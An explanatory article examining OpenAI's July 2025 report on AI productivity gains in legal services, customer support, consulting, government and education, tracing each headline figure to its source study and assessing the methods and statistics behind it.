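# OpenAI's report on the sectors with AI productivity gains

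## What OpenAI reported and when

*Unlocking Economic Opportunity: A First Look at ChatGPT-Powered Productivity* is a 12-page report that OpenAI published on 22 July 2025. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, and the company's economic research team wrote it. They identified five fields in which people had got more done or saved time using AI: legal services, customer support, consulting, government services and education. The report is difficult to interpret mainly because the evidence for these five fields comes from other people's studies, which use quite different methods.

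OpenAI timed the release to an appearance by its chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation, according to Axios' *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits* (2025). Fortune (2025) dates that appearance to 22 July. A source familiar with Altman's thinking told Axios that the company would spend the week arguing that AI's benefits spread when many people have the tools. In the announcement accompanying the report, OpenAI (2025) assumed that AI would enlarge the economy and treated the division of the gains as the open question. The report was therefore also advocacy, so readers have some reason to ask how OpenAI chose its figures, though no reason to doubt the figures themselves.

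Other OpenAI publications are easy to mistake for this one. OpenAI's *Unlocking Economic Opportunity in the Golden State* (2025), a report on California with a nearly identical title, followed within weeks. The two reports that OpenAI published on 12 August 2026 measure how much companies use its products rather than productivity.

On the day of the July 2025 report, OpenAI also announced that Chatterji would work for 12 months with Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, and Michael Strain, an economist at Georgetown University and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They were to draw up a research agenda and metrics for AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and the work was to be based at a new OpenAI Workshop in Washington. The 12 months ended in July 2026, and the collaboration does not appear to have produced a joint publication. In September 2025 Strain commented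 in National Review, as an outside reader, on a study by Chatterji and others of how people use ChatGPT, and was surprised that 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Neither Furman nor Strain was on OpenAI's list of outside economic collaborators in November 2026. The closest thing to a successor is the Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI (2026) opened in June 2026 for outside economists to propose projects that use the company's tools and data. OpenAI's announcement of it does not mention the earlier collaboration.

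### The five sectors and the source of each figure

*These Sectors Are Seeing the Biggest AI Productivity Gains* (Mousicos, 2025), an article on the technology site Tech.co, listed all five sectors with their figures, from which the studies can be identified. The law study is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), in which law students did legal work with and without AI. There were 127 students, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of the University of Michigan's law school. The customer support figure comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who followed call-centre agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant. The consulting figures come from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants. The government services figure comes from the Pennsylvania state government's own trial of ChatGPT, and the polling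 firm Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed teachers.

| Sector | Headline figure | Source study | Design | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | Productivity 34% to 140% higher | Schwarcz and colleagues | Randomised experiment with law students | o1-preview, an OpenAI model |
| Customer support | 14% more productive on average | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Staggered rollout in one company | An assistant running on an OpenAI model |
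| Consulting | 25% more efficient, 12% more tasks, 40% higher quality | Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Randomised experiment with consultants | GPT-4, an OpenAI model |
| Government services | 95 minutes saved per day | Pennsylvania state government | Self-reports by staff | ChatGPT |
| Education | Nearly six hours saved per week | Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation | Self-reports by over 2,200 teachers | AI tools in general |

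In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who works with AI. In a staggered rollout, an employer introduces the tool to different workers on different dates. A self-report is a worker's own estimate of the time saved. Press accounts tended not to distinguish between them. Of the five groups, only the civil servants and the teachers reported considerable time savings, while researchers measured the work of the other three. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has proof its tools are making workers more productive* said that all five had reported such savings.

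The table lists sectors where somebody had run a study that OpenAI picked. It is not a ranking, despite the title Mousicos chose, because nobody compared the five sectors with one another or with the rest of the economy. The list also differs from OpenAI's own customer base. Finance and insurance accounted for 20% of its enterprise customers, manufacturing for 9% and education services for 6%, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI takes stab at gauging productivity gains, AI economic impact*, but neither finance nor manufacturing is among the five. Customer support is hardly a sector, since banks, airlines and software companies all have it.

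Constellation Research remarked that technology vendors' studies of their own products always have some element of marketing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (2026) relayed a January 2026 Financial Times report that Chatterji's department had been criticized for selective research that supports OpenAI's technology. For the July 2025 report, this concern applies more to the choice of studies than to the numbers in them. Mousicos mentions research that found AI had no effect on hours or pay, but the list of five includes no such research. The legal study, at least, does not look like a vendor's product, because two law firms and two law schools paid for it, while OpenAI gave the participants free access to its model and no money.

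OpenAI drew on its own records to describe who uses ChatGPT and for what. Users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, over 330 million of them in the United States. Climateer Investing's *OpenAI Says Legal Services; Consulting; And Government Services Are Seeing Productivity Gains* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the report's opening, lists learning as the purpose of 20% of US messages and better written communication as the purpose of 18%. Constellation Research adds 7% for programming, data science and mathematics, and 5% for design and creative work. It also reports that 24% of US users were between 18 and 24, and 32% between 25 and 34. None of these figures measures productivity, because a count of messages shows demand for the tool but not what users produced with it.

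OpenAI published two versions of one of the report's best-known figures. In the report, Chatterji's team wrote that 28% of employed US adults use ChatGPT at work, up from 8% in 2023. The announcement published the same day applies the 28% only to employed adults "who have ever used ChatGPT". If half of all employed adults had tried ChatGPT, the second version would mean that only 14% of all employed adults used it at work. Both versions rely on survey answers, because message logs can't be used to count the employed people who never open ChatGPT.

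The announcement also differs from the press accounts on what saved the teachers time. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had saved them nearly six hours a week. Mousicos credited "AI", which is the safer wording because teachers also use other companies' tools.

### The figure for lawyers

Mousicos printed a productivity gain for lawyers of 34% to 240%, but the 240% is an error. Constellation Research, summarising the same report, printed 34% to 140%. Schwarcz and colleagues gave the same range for o1-preview in the abstract of the first version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the source of the figure. They gave 38% to 115% for Vincent AI, a commercial tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, reported both ranges four months before OpenAI's report came out.

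It may be a misprint. It may also come from a common confusion, because a rise of 140% leaves output at 240% of its starting level. But the same confusion should have changed the lower end to 134%, and Mousicos left it at 34%.

The correct range comes from a study of upper-level law students, so "lawyers" is a loose description. It covers the five tasks out of six on which the researchers found a statistically significant gain, though both press accounts attach it to all six. In the later journal version, published in 2026, Schwarcz and colleagues put the significant gains from the two tools at 50% to 130%, which supersedes OpenAI's figure.

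### Productivity and time saved

A RAND paper on productivity growth defines labour productivity as inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes this measure every quarter. Chatterji's team opened their report by noting that US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, one percentage point slower than in the late 1990s. But two of the report's five headline figures are amounts of time saved, and converting those into output per hour requires a formula and an assumption.

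Suppose a worker produces an amount Q in H hours, and that with AI the same Q takes a share s less time. The work now needs (1 − s) × H hours, so the worker's pace is 1/(1 − s) times what it was. If the worker refills the freed hours with equal work at the new pace, output over the full H hours is Q/(1 − s), and output per hour has risen by

1/(1 − s) − 1.

Pennsylvania's 95 minutes are 19.8% of an eight-hour day. With s = 0.198, the formula gives a gain of about 25%. The gain is larger than the share of time saved because the freed minutes are also worked at the faster pace. Mousicos described the saving as an extra eight-hour day each week, which is roughly accurate as a measure of time, since five times 95 minutes is 475. At the new pace, those 475 minutes would be enough for work that used to take nearly ten hours.

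The estimated gain depends mostly on the assumption about how workers use the freed time. If they spend it on work where AI doesn't help, they do that work at the old pace and the gain is 19.8%. If half of the time goes into equal work at the new pace and the rest is lost, the gain is about 12%. If all of it is lost and the working day stays the same length, output per hour does not change, even if the worker's day is easier. (If an employer cut the paid day by 95 minutes, output per hour would also rise by 25%, with no increase in total output.) A survey that measures only time saved cannot distinguish these cases.

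The formula also helps check the legal study. LawNext reports that o1-preview cut the time for five of the six assignments by 12% to 28%. Speed alone would therefore raise productivity by 14% to 39%, far less than 140%, so the researchers must have counted better work as more output. If the largest time saving and the largest productivity gain came from the same assignment, the quality score would have had to rise by about 73% (2.4 × 0.72 = 1.73). Counting quality this way is defensible in an experiment, but it doesn't increase the number of letters a client receives. Whether official statistics count a better letter as more output depends on how statisticians adjust prices for quality.

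### Tasks, occupations and sectors

A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a complaint. An occupation is a job made up of many tasks, and a sector is all the organisations in one line of business and everyone who works in them. Each study behind OpenAI's list covers certain tasks or one group of workers, and the word "sector" first appears in the summary.

Productivity gains on particular tasks shrink when averaged over a worker's whole job, and shrink again when averaged over a sector. If AI raises output per hour by 25% on tasks that fill 30% of a lawyer's week, those tasks now take 24% of the old week. The other tasks still take 70%, so the same work takes 94% of the time and the lawyer's productivity rises by about 6%. If lawyers work half of the hours in the sector, and the secretaries, managers and accountants who work the other half gain nothing, the sector gains about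 3%, provided that clients want the additional work.

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Under Hulten's theorem, the share of national output that comes from tasks AI can do limits the total gain from AI. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a literature review from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes one such calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, would rise by less than 0.66% over ten years. Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model were less cautious. They estimated that current tools save about 25% of labour costs where firms use them, and that about 10% of US output is open to this effect in the short run. Both results depend heavily on assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how many firms adopt it, and AI has improved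 quickly since. The reasoning still holds, but the estimated gain grows with the share of output that comes from tasks AI can do.

A further complication is that people use AI for tasks outside their own occupations. For *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), OpenAI analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, the share was 43.5%. One of OpenAI's examples is a small-business owner who reviews a contract without outside help. The gain is on a legal task but occurs in the owner's line of business, and the legal sector may have lost a client.

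### What each kind of evidence can establish

A randomised experiment is the best way to find out whether the tool caused the difference. In the legal study, as registered by Barry (2024) in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, each student is randomly assigned a tool, or none, for each task, so ability and motivation should balance out between the groups. However, researchers pick the tasks, which may suit AI better or worse than a normal working week does. A staggered rollout is more realistic but gives less certainty about the cause. The Brynjolfsson study was early evidence of this kind from a real workplace, a Fortune 500 company, as Fortune (2023) reported. Workers who still lack the tool serve as the comparison, and the result is sound if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, but not if, for example, managers give the tool first to teams that are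 already improving.

Surveys can cover the many jobs in which nobody measures output. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that companies often have no baseline for people who write emails and reports. Without one, they can't compare output before and after adopting AI. But a teacher who reports saving six hours is estimating how long that week's work would have taken without AI, which the teacher never observed. Self-reports are good evidence that people use a tool and find it worthwhile, but weak evidence of how much time it saves.

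Usage records show exactly what people ask for and how often, across far more users than any experiment could recruit. At an April 2026 panel hosted by OpenAI, Chatterji and the other speakers argued that these records give a more grounded picture of AI's effect on work than estimates of which jobs AI could affect in theory. But the records don't include hours worked or the value of what people made, so they can't show whether a message saved time or wasted it. The speakers also expected the broader effects on productivity to take time to show up in traditional data.

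## Experiments with lawyers and consultants

Of the five fields in OpenAI's report, only law and consulting have headline figures that come from randomised experiments. Both experiments are good evidence that AI helped people with most of the tasks the researchers set, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages, which depend on how graders scored the work. People in the consulting experiment did worse with AI on one task, and none of the headline figures includes that result.

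### Six legal assignments

*AI-Powered Lawyering* recruited second-year, third-year and master's law students from the researchers' own universities, Minnesota and Michigan, in September 2024 and ran the experiment that October, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. At least one researcher designed each assignment with a practising lawyer to match the work a law firm gives a first- or second-year associate.

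After some training in the tools, each student did two randomly chosen assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Vincent AI, the tool that looks up legal sources, also supplies ready-made prompts for common jobs, so its users need less skill in writing prompts. Graders scored the papers for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, as Needham (2025) describes in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. They did not know which tool, if any, a student had used.

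Quality rose on four of the six assignments with each tool, but not on the same four.

| Assignment | Quality with o1-preview | Quality with Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a client | No clear gain | Higher |
| Memo to a partner | Higher | Higher |
| Analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | Higher | Higher |
| Motion asking a court to consolidate cases | Higher | Higher |
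| Persuasive letter about a non-compete clause | Higher | No clear gain |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that where quality rose, it rose by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. The non-disclosure agreement was the only contract among the six tasks, so the experiment provides no evidence that AI improves the work of lawyers who draft contracts for a living, although it may save them time.

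Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. With o1-preview, students also wrote deeper legal analysis on three assignments. Accuracy hardly changed. It rose with o1-preview only on the complaint, where students had to concentrate on a single document, and fell with Vincent AI on one assignment. This limits the result, because a well-organised memo that gets the law wrong is worth less to a client than its overall grade suggests.

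The researchers also counted hallucinations, which are facts that an AI model makes up. They found 11 in work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four without AI. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 papers, so even with o1-preview there was only about one hallucination for every 23 papers. Chance alone would split 15 hallucinations at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about one time in eight, so the difference between o1-preview and unaided work is suggestive at best.

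Vincent AI cut the time by 14% to 37% on five assignments, compared with 12% to 28% for o1-preview, while o1-preview improved quality more. In a questionnaire afterwards, students rated the tools the other way round, with o1-preview better for speed and Vincent AI better for quality. They had used both tools within the same month and still misjudged them, which is a reason for caution about any figure based on workers' own impressions.

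Weaker students gained the most. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Vincent AI mainly made them faster, while o1-preview mainly improved their work. Researchers have seen something similar among customer support agents.

### How speed and quality combine into one percentage

Neither the abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* nor LawNext's account gives the formula behind the productivity figures. The natural candidate is quality per minute. Take the persuasive letter, and suppose for illustration that students without AI take 100 minutes and earn 50 points. Suppose also that o1-preview has both of its largest reported effects on this letter, a 28% cut in time and a 28% rise in quality. Students then earn 64 points in 72 minutes, and their rate goes from 0.50 to 0.89 points per minute:

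1.28 / 0.72 − 1 = 0.78, a gain of 78%.

This is far below the reported maximum of 140%, even though the example assumes that the largest time saving and the largest quality gain occurred on the same assignment. Vincent AI's largest effects combine to 83%, which is also below its reported maximum of 115%.

So the researchers probably computed productivity in some other way. They may have averaged each student's points per minute, in which case a few very fast students would push the average up. If two students each earn 60 points, one in 30 minutes and the other in 120, their rates are 2.0 and 0.5 points per minute, which average 1.25. But a firm that pays for all 150 minutes gets 120 points of work, or 0.8 per minute. If something like this happened, 140% is correct for the average student's rate but overstates what an employer would gain.

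Each percentage also comes from a small number of students' papers. With 127 students split across three conditions, only about 42 did each assignment in each condition. Estimates from groups of that size vary a good deal by chance, and the highest estimate in a range tends to be the one that chance raised most. For a new assignment of the same kind, the middle of the range is a better guess than 140%, or than the 130% in the journal version. That guess should also take into account the sixth assignment, on which productivity did not rise significantly.

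### The consulting experiment

The consulting experiment had a stronger sample of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the journal version of a September 2023 working paper. BCG collected the data and three of the nine authors worked there, so the firm had a stake in the study. However, the researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, which leaves less room for choosing favourable results afterwards.

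Participants who made an honest effort received recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5% lost this recognition, and BCG told supervisors how well participants in the top 20% had done.

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to a set of tasks on developing a new product and 373 to a set on solving a business problem. Within each set, everyone first did a similar task without AI to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of three groups. One group continued without AI, another used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, and the third used GPT-4 after watching videos and reading documents on how to write prompts.

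OpenAI's figures come from the 18 product development tasks that the consultants did for a shoe company. These included proposing at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market, dividing the footwear market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to employees. The researchers had tried the tasks on GPT-4 beforehand to confirm that it could produce useful answers from simple prompts, so the figures measure gains on work they already knew suited the tool.

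The "12% more tasks" figure is sound, but the number of tasks limited how large it could be. Consultants without AI completed 82% of the 18 tasks, and the two groups with GPT-4 completed 91% and 93%. A group that completed all 18 would have done only 21% more than the consultants without AI.

OpenAI's "25% more efficient" refers to time saved. Consultants without GPT-4 took about 84 minutes to reach the last task, and those with it took 61 to 65. By the formula given earlier, taking 25% less time means working about 33% faster, so OpenAI's wording slightly understates the effect on speed.

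The "40% higher quality" figure is the least secure of the three. It comes from the 2023 working paper, and the journal version gives 32%. Three human graders scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training. GPT-4 also graded the answers. Its scores were about 1.2 to 1.3 points higher for consultants who had used AI, a gap similar to the human graders', but it gave the unaided consultants 7.1, so the gain was only 17% to 19%. When students of product and industrial design with footwear experience rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%.

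These numbers can all be right. A score from 1 to 10 has no natural zero, unlike a count of hours or finished tasks, so a percentage change in it depends heavily on where the graders start. We can safely conclude that the answers improved, by a bit more than one point out of ten on most ways of grading. The same caution applies to the legal experiment, where the productivity figure is partly based on graders' scores.

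In a widely quoted comparison, the working paper also reports that consultants in the bottom half at baseline improved by 43% with AI, and those in the top half by 17%. But these figures compare each half with its own earlier score, not with similar consultants who had no AI. Some consultants landed in the bottom half because they had a bad hour, and would probably do better the next time with or without GPT-4, while some in the top half had been lucky and would probably do worse. This widens the gap between the two figures, so the true difference in benefit is probably smaller. Some difference probably remains, since weaker law students also gained more.

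### The task beyond GPT-4's ability

For the other 373 consultants, BCG and the researchers designed a case that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials. The consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They received a spreadsheet of financial data, along with notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

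Without AI, 84.5% of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. The average drop was 19 percentage points, or about 23% relative to the unaided group, although the abstract describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be correct. The training seems to have reduced accuracy, perhaps because it gave people more confidence in the tool, but the difference between the two AI groups is small enough that it could be chance.

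The consultants with AI were also faster, by 18% without the training and 30% with it. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations made with AI 18% to 25% higher for coherence and persuasiveness. Even among wrong recommendations, those made with AI scored higher. This may be the experiment's most worrying result for clients, who usually don't know the right answer either.

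Measuring productivity by correct answers per hour would have hidden the rise in errors, which matters more than speed to a company that needs one good decision. Consultants without AI gave 1.35 correct answers per hour (the share of correct answers divided by the time taken), and those with GPT-4 gave 1.37, with or without training. By this measure, AI made them about 2% more productive, but the share of wrong recommendations rose from 15.5% to between 29% and 40%.

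Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this pattern a jagged frontier. The frontier is the boundary of what AI can do well, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side. Consultants had difficulty telling which side a task was on, even though both kinds resembled their ordinary work.

OpenAI's three headline figures for consulting all come from the shoe tasks. Nearly half of the participants worked instead on the brand case, where using AI harmed performance. The researchers chose the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did them well and the brand case because it did not, and the experiment does not estimate how much of a consultant's week resembles each. Its results therefore do not show that AI helps consultants in general or that it harms half of consulting work.

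### From assignments to a firm's output

Random assignment provides strong evidence that AI caused the differences in performance on these tasks. The consultants with and without GPT-4 did not differ significantly in sex, native language, length of service or openness to technology. In the legal experiment, each student worked under all three conditions, so differences in ability between students were unlikely to favor any one condition.

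The recorded times cover the students' work only until they handed it in. In a law firm, a partner would then have to read the memo and somebody would have to check the citations. The 11 hallucinations with o1-preview did no harm in the experiment, but a single one in a court filing could cost a firm far more than the saved minutes were worth.

Clients also affect how much lawyers can use AI. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, point out that corporate clients may restrict its use in their instructions to outside lawyers. In their economic model, clients forbid AI on the highest-stakes cases because mistakes there do the most harm. If real clients behave that way, a firm may be unable to use even an excellent AI tool on its most valuable work.

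Law firms mostly bill by the hour, so when AI saves lawyers time, a firm earns less unless it finds more work or raises its rates. Schwarcz told Bloomberg Law, in *AI's Legal Work Impact Likely on Speed, Not Quality, Study Says*, that clients should already expect to pay much less or get much more. At the top of the market, clients seem to be paying more. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest US law firms rose by 13% in 2025, while billable hours at 50 of them rose by only 0.1%. Rates rose by about 9%, so much of the revenue growth reflects higher prices rather than more work done per hour. They also don't attribute the change to AI. Clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms before ChatGPT existed, leaving the expensive firms with higher-priced work.

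According to a Lawfare podcast, arms races in litigation are one of three bottlenecks that keep AI from lowering legal costs, along with rules on who may practise law and the need for human oversight. If both sides can draft motions in half the time, each may file twice as many. The lawyers would then be more productive on every task, but the dispute would cost their clients as much as before.

### Experiments with newer tools

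All the models in these two experiments are obsolete, so the gains may have grown since. There have been enough experiments in law to check this roughly. The time savings have stayed about the same, but newer models also improve the quality of the work.

In *Lawyering in the Age of AI* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz reported a trial of GPT-4 with 59 law students, who worked up to 32% faster with AI, while the quality of their work changed little. In an experiment with o1-preview, a later model, the largest time saving was similar at 28%, but quality rose on most assignments. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different assignments. However, Schwarcz helped to run both, and the researchers regard the improvement in quality as the main change from GPT-4.

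How a tool presents its help also matters. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students complaints to work on. Students who saw passages that AI had highlighted in the text finished 30% sooner with no measurable loss of quality. Those who got an AI summary were neither faster nor better than students with no help. One plausible explanation is that a careful reader still has to read the original to trust a summary.

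The most detailed recent experiment tested AI assistance for reviewing default judgments, which a court can grant to the plaintiff when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In these cases, no opposing lawyer points out mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Defendants there respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and the court's lawyers have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each case. The researchers audited 188 of the court's default judgments and concluded that it should have refused 4% outright, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections in 32%.

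They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each legal requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the supporting passage from the case file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each student 12 cases with a ten-minute limit per case. Students with the assistant took 25.9% less time per requirement on average and were 6.0% more accurate.

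| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the suit came in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
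| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Only the first three gains in accuracy are statistically significant. All the time savings are significant except those for the record of ownership and the proof of agreement. The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for one fact, which they could confirm quickly once they had the quotation. It saved less time on the record of ownership, which takes more reasoning, and on the proof of agreement, which students could find quickly without help.

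The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than either unaided students or the assistant alone. But the BCG consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it. The two tasks differ in many ways, but ease of checking probably explains much of the difference in results, since a quotation with a page number takes seconds to verify and a persuasive argument about a brand takes longer.

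On the quality-per-minute measure, the court assistant's gain is about 43% (1.06 / 0.741 = 1.43), near the lower end of the range for o1-preview. But the task is a small part of the court's work. The court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. If staff saved 25.9% of the four minutes they spend on each, they would save about 520 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job in the largest trial court in the United States. Fewer wrongful judgments would probably matter more to the public than those hours. But the court's staff are more experienced than the students, and Worledge and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept that justifies a more realistic test.

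Stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, according to the summary of *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Law about Schwarcz's more recent research. The suggested causes are fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI. If that finding holds up, it is an exception to the usual pattern, in which skilled people gain less from AI but still gain something.

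Other tests compare lawyers with AI tools working alone. In early 2025 the *Vals Legal AI Report*, by the testing company Vals AI, showed that legal AI tools did better than lawyers on four tasks that involved analysing documents and extracting information, and matched them at putting events in chronological order. Such tests don't measure how much time a lawyer saves by using a tool.

Results on legal benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, show how fast the tools are changing. Zhang and colleagues collected results from several of them. On LegalBench, which tests legal reasoning, the best score rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. On a harder benchmark of multi-step tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, the best model fully completed about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that makes competing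 benchmarks, but it did not make either of these two.

Harvey's benchmark also shows that AI's abilities are still uneven. In a separate evaluation, the best model met about 83% of the individual criteria. A model can meet most of the criteria and still fail most of the tasks, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. A lawyer then has to find what is missing, and the value of better models will depend largely on how long this takes. None of the experiments described here measured this time with a model released in 2026, so they may well understate what current tools can do for a lawyer.

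The consulting evidence is older still. OpenAI's figures measure how a model from April 2023 affected the work of people designing a shoe. The BCG experiment does not appear to have been repeated with a newer model. Several of the BCG researchers published another field experiment in June 2026, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues), but it studies teamwork. Current models might well solve the brand case that GPT-4 failed, and consultants may have moved on to harder problems that mislead current models.

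## The introduction of an AI assistant in customer support

Customer support is the only field on OpenAI's list where researchers measured what people produced in their ordinary jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed support workers while their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found the 14% gain. The study is strong evidence that the assistant raised output at that company, but it is a poor guide to support work today because the assistant ran on a model from 2020 and could only suggest replies to the workers. Later trials have found smaller average gains from such assistants, and mixed results from AI systems that answer customers directly.

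### The company and its assistant

The employer was a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized firms in the United States. The data cover 5,172 support workers, 89% of them outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. They answered technical questions in chats that typically lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. During the study, 1,636 of them got the assistant, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter.

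A separate AI company built the tool by further training GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on past support chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by the best workers. During a conversation, the assistant showed the worker suggested replies and links to the employer's technical documents. The worker could send, edit or ignore a suggestion, and the customer saw only what the worker sent. The assistant offered nothing on topics with too few past examples. Workers followed 38% of its suggestions on average.

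The phrase "ChatGPT-powered" in the title of OpenAI's report is wrong for this study, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, well over a year after most of these workers got their assistant. The assistant did run on an OpenAI model, but another company had adapted that model using the employer's own chats. Someone who uses ChatGPT today gets a far better model without that adaptation, so their productivity gain could be larger or smaller than in the study.

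The main outcome was the number of customer issues a worker resolved per hour, which is close to the textbook definition of labour productivity and does not have to be estimated from time saved. It equals the number of chats handled per hour multiplied by the share resolved. Before the assistant was introduced, workers handled about 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or just under two an hour. With the assistant, chats became 8.5% shorter and workers handled about 15% more of them per hour, partly by working on several at once. The share resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, and there was no sign that average quality fell.

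The journal version, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025, gives 15% instead of 14%. The estimated effect is 0.30 extra resolutions per hour in both versions. The working paper compares this with an average of 2.12 and gets 13.8%, while the later manuscript compares it with the 1.97 per hour that workers resolved before they had the assistant and gets 15.2%. OpenAI used the older figure, but the difference is trivial.

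### How a staggered rollout identifies an effect

Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, and those who never got it resolved 1.7. The assistant doesn't explain the whole gap, because the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 before they had it. A staggered rollout makes it possible to compare changes in workers' rates instead of the rates themselves. The example below uses invented numbers. Ana gets the assistant at the start of December, and Ben is still waiting for it.

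| Worker | Issues per hour in November | Issues per hour in December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Ben | 1.8 | 2.0 | +0.2 |

Ana's improvement of 0.5 includes the effects of anything else that changed in December, such as easier questions from customers. Ben worked the same month without the assistant, so his improvement of 0.2 is an estimate of how much Ana would have improved without it. The effect of the assistant is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 issues per hour, or 15% of Ana's November output. It doesn't matter that Ben started at a lower level. When he gets the assistant in January, the researchers compare his change with that of Carla, who is still waiting, and they average such comparisons over all workers and months.

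Ana would be a bad comparison for Ben in January. If she is still learning to use the assistant and gains another 0.1 from it, subtracting her change from Ben's would make his benefit look 0.1 too small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with several statistical methods that avoid such comparisons.

The method assumes that Ana and Ben would have followed the same trend without the assistant. Suppose Ana is a new recruit who would have improved by 0.4 without it. Then the true effect is only 0.1, a third of the calculated effect. Nobody can observe what Ana would have done, so researchers can make the assumption more plausible but can't confirm it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.47 when they adjusted only for time and location, and 0.30 when they also adjusted for differences between individual workers and for each worker's months in the job.

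The order in which workers got the assistant was partly an accident of scheduling, because two employees of the AI company ran all the training sessions and the employer had paid for a limited number of users. But managers chose whom to send, and may have favoured people who were about to improve. To test this, the researchers replaced each worker's starting date with the date when the first person on their team got access. The estimate rose to 0.55, so favouritism within teams is unlikely to explain the gain. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, although the researchers had no record of who was in its control group and used everyone without access instead. Another possible check, used in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* for a rollout at a different company, is whether workers' characteristics predict how early they get the tool.

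### Who gained, and what they learned

The effect on many workers differed widely from the average. The weakest fifth, judged by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more issues per hour with the assistant. The output of the strongest fifth did not change significantly, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Economists call this narrowing of the gap between workers "skill levelling", and there was a similar pattern in the consulting experiment.

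Experience mattered in the same way. With the assistant, workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New workers started at about 1.8 issues an hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, instead of eight to ten months without it.

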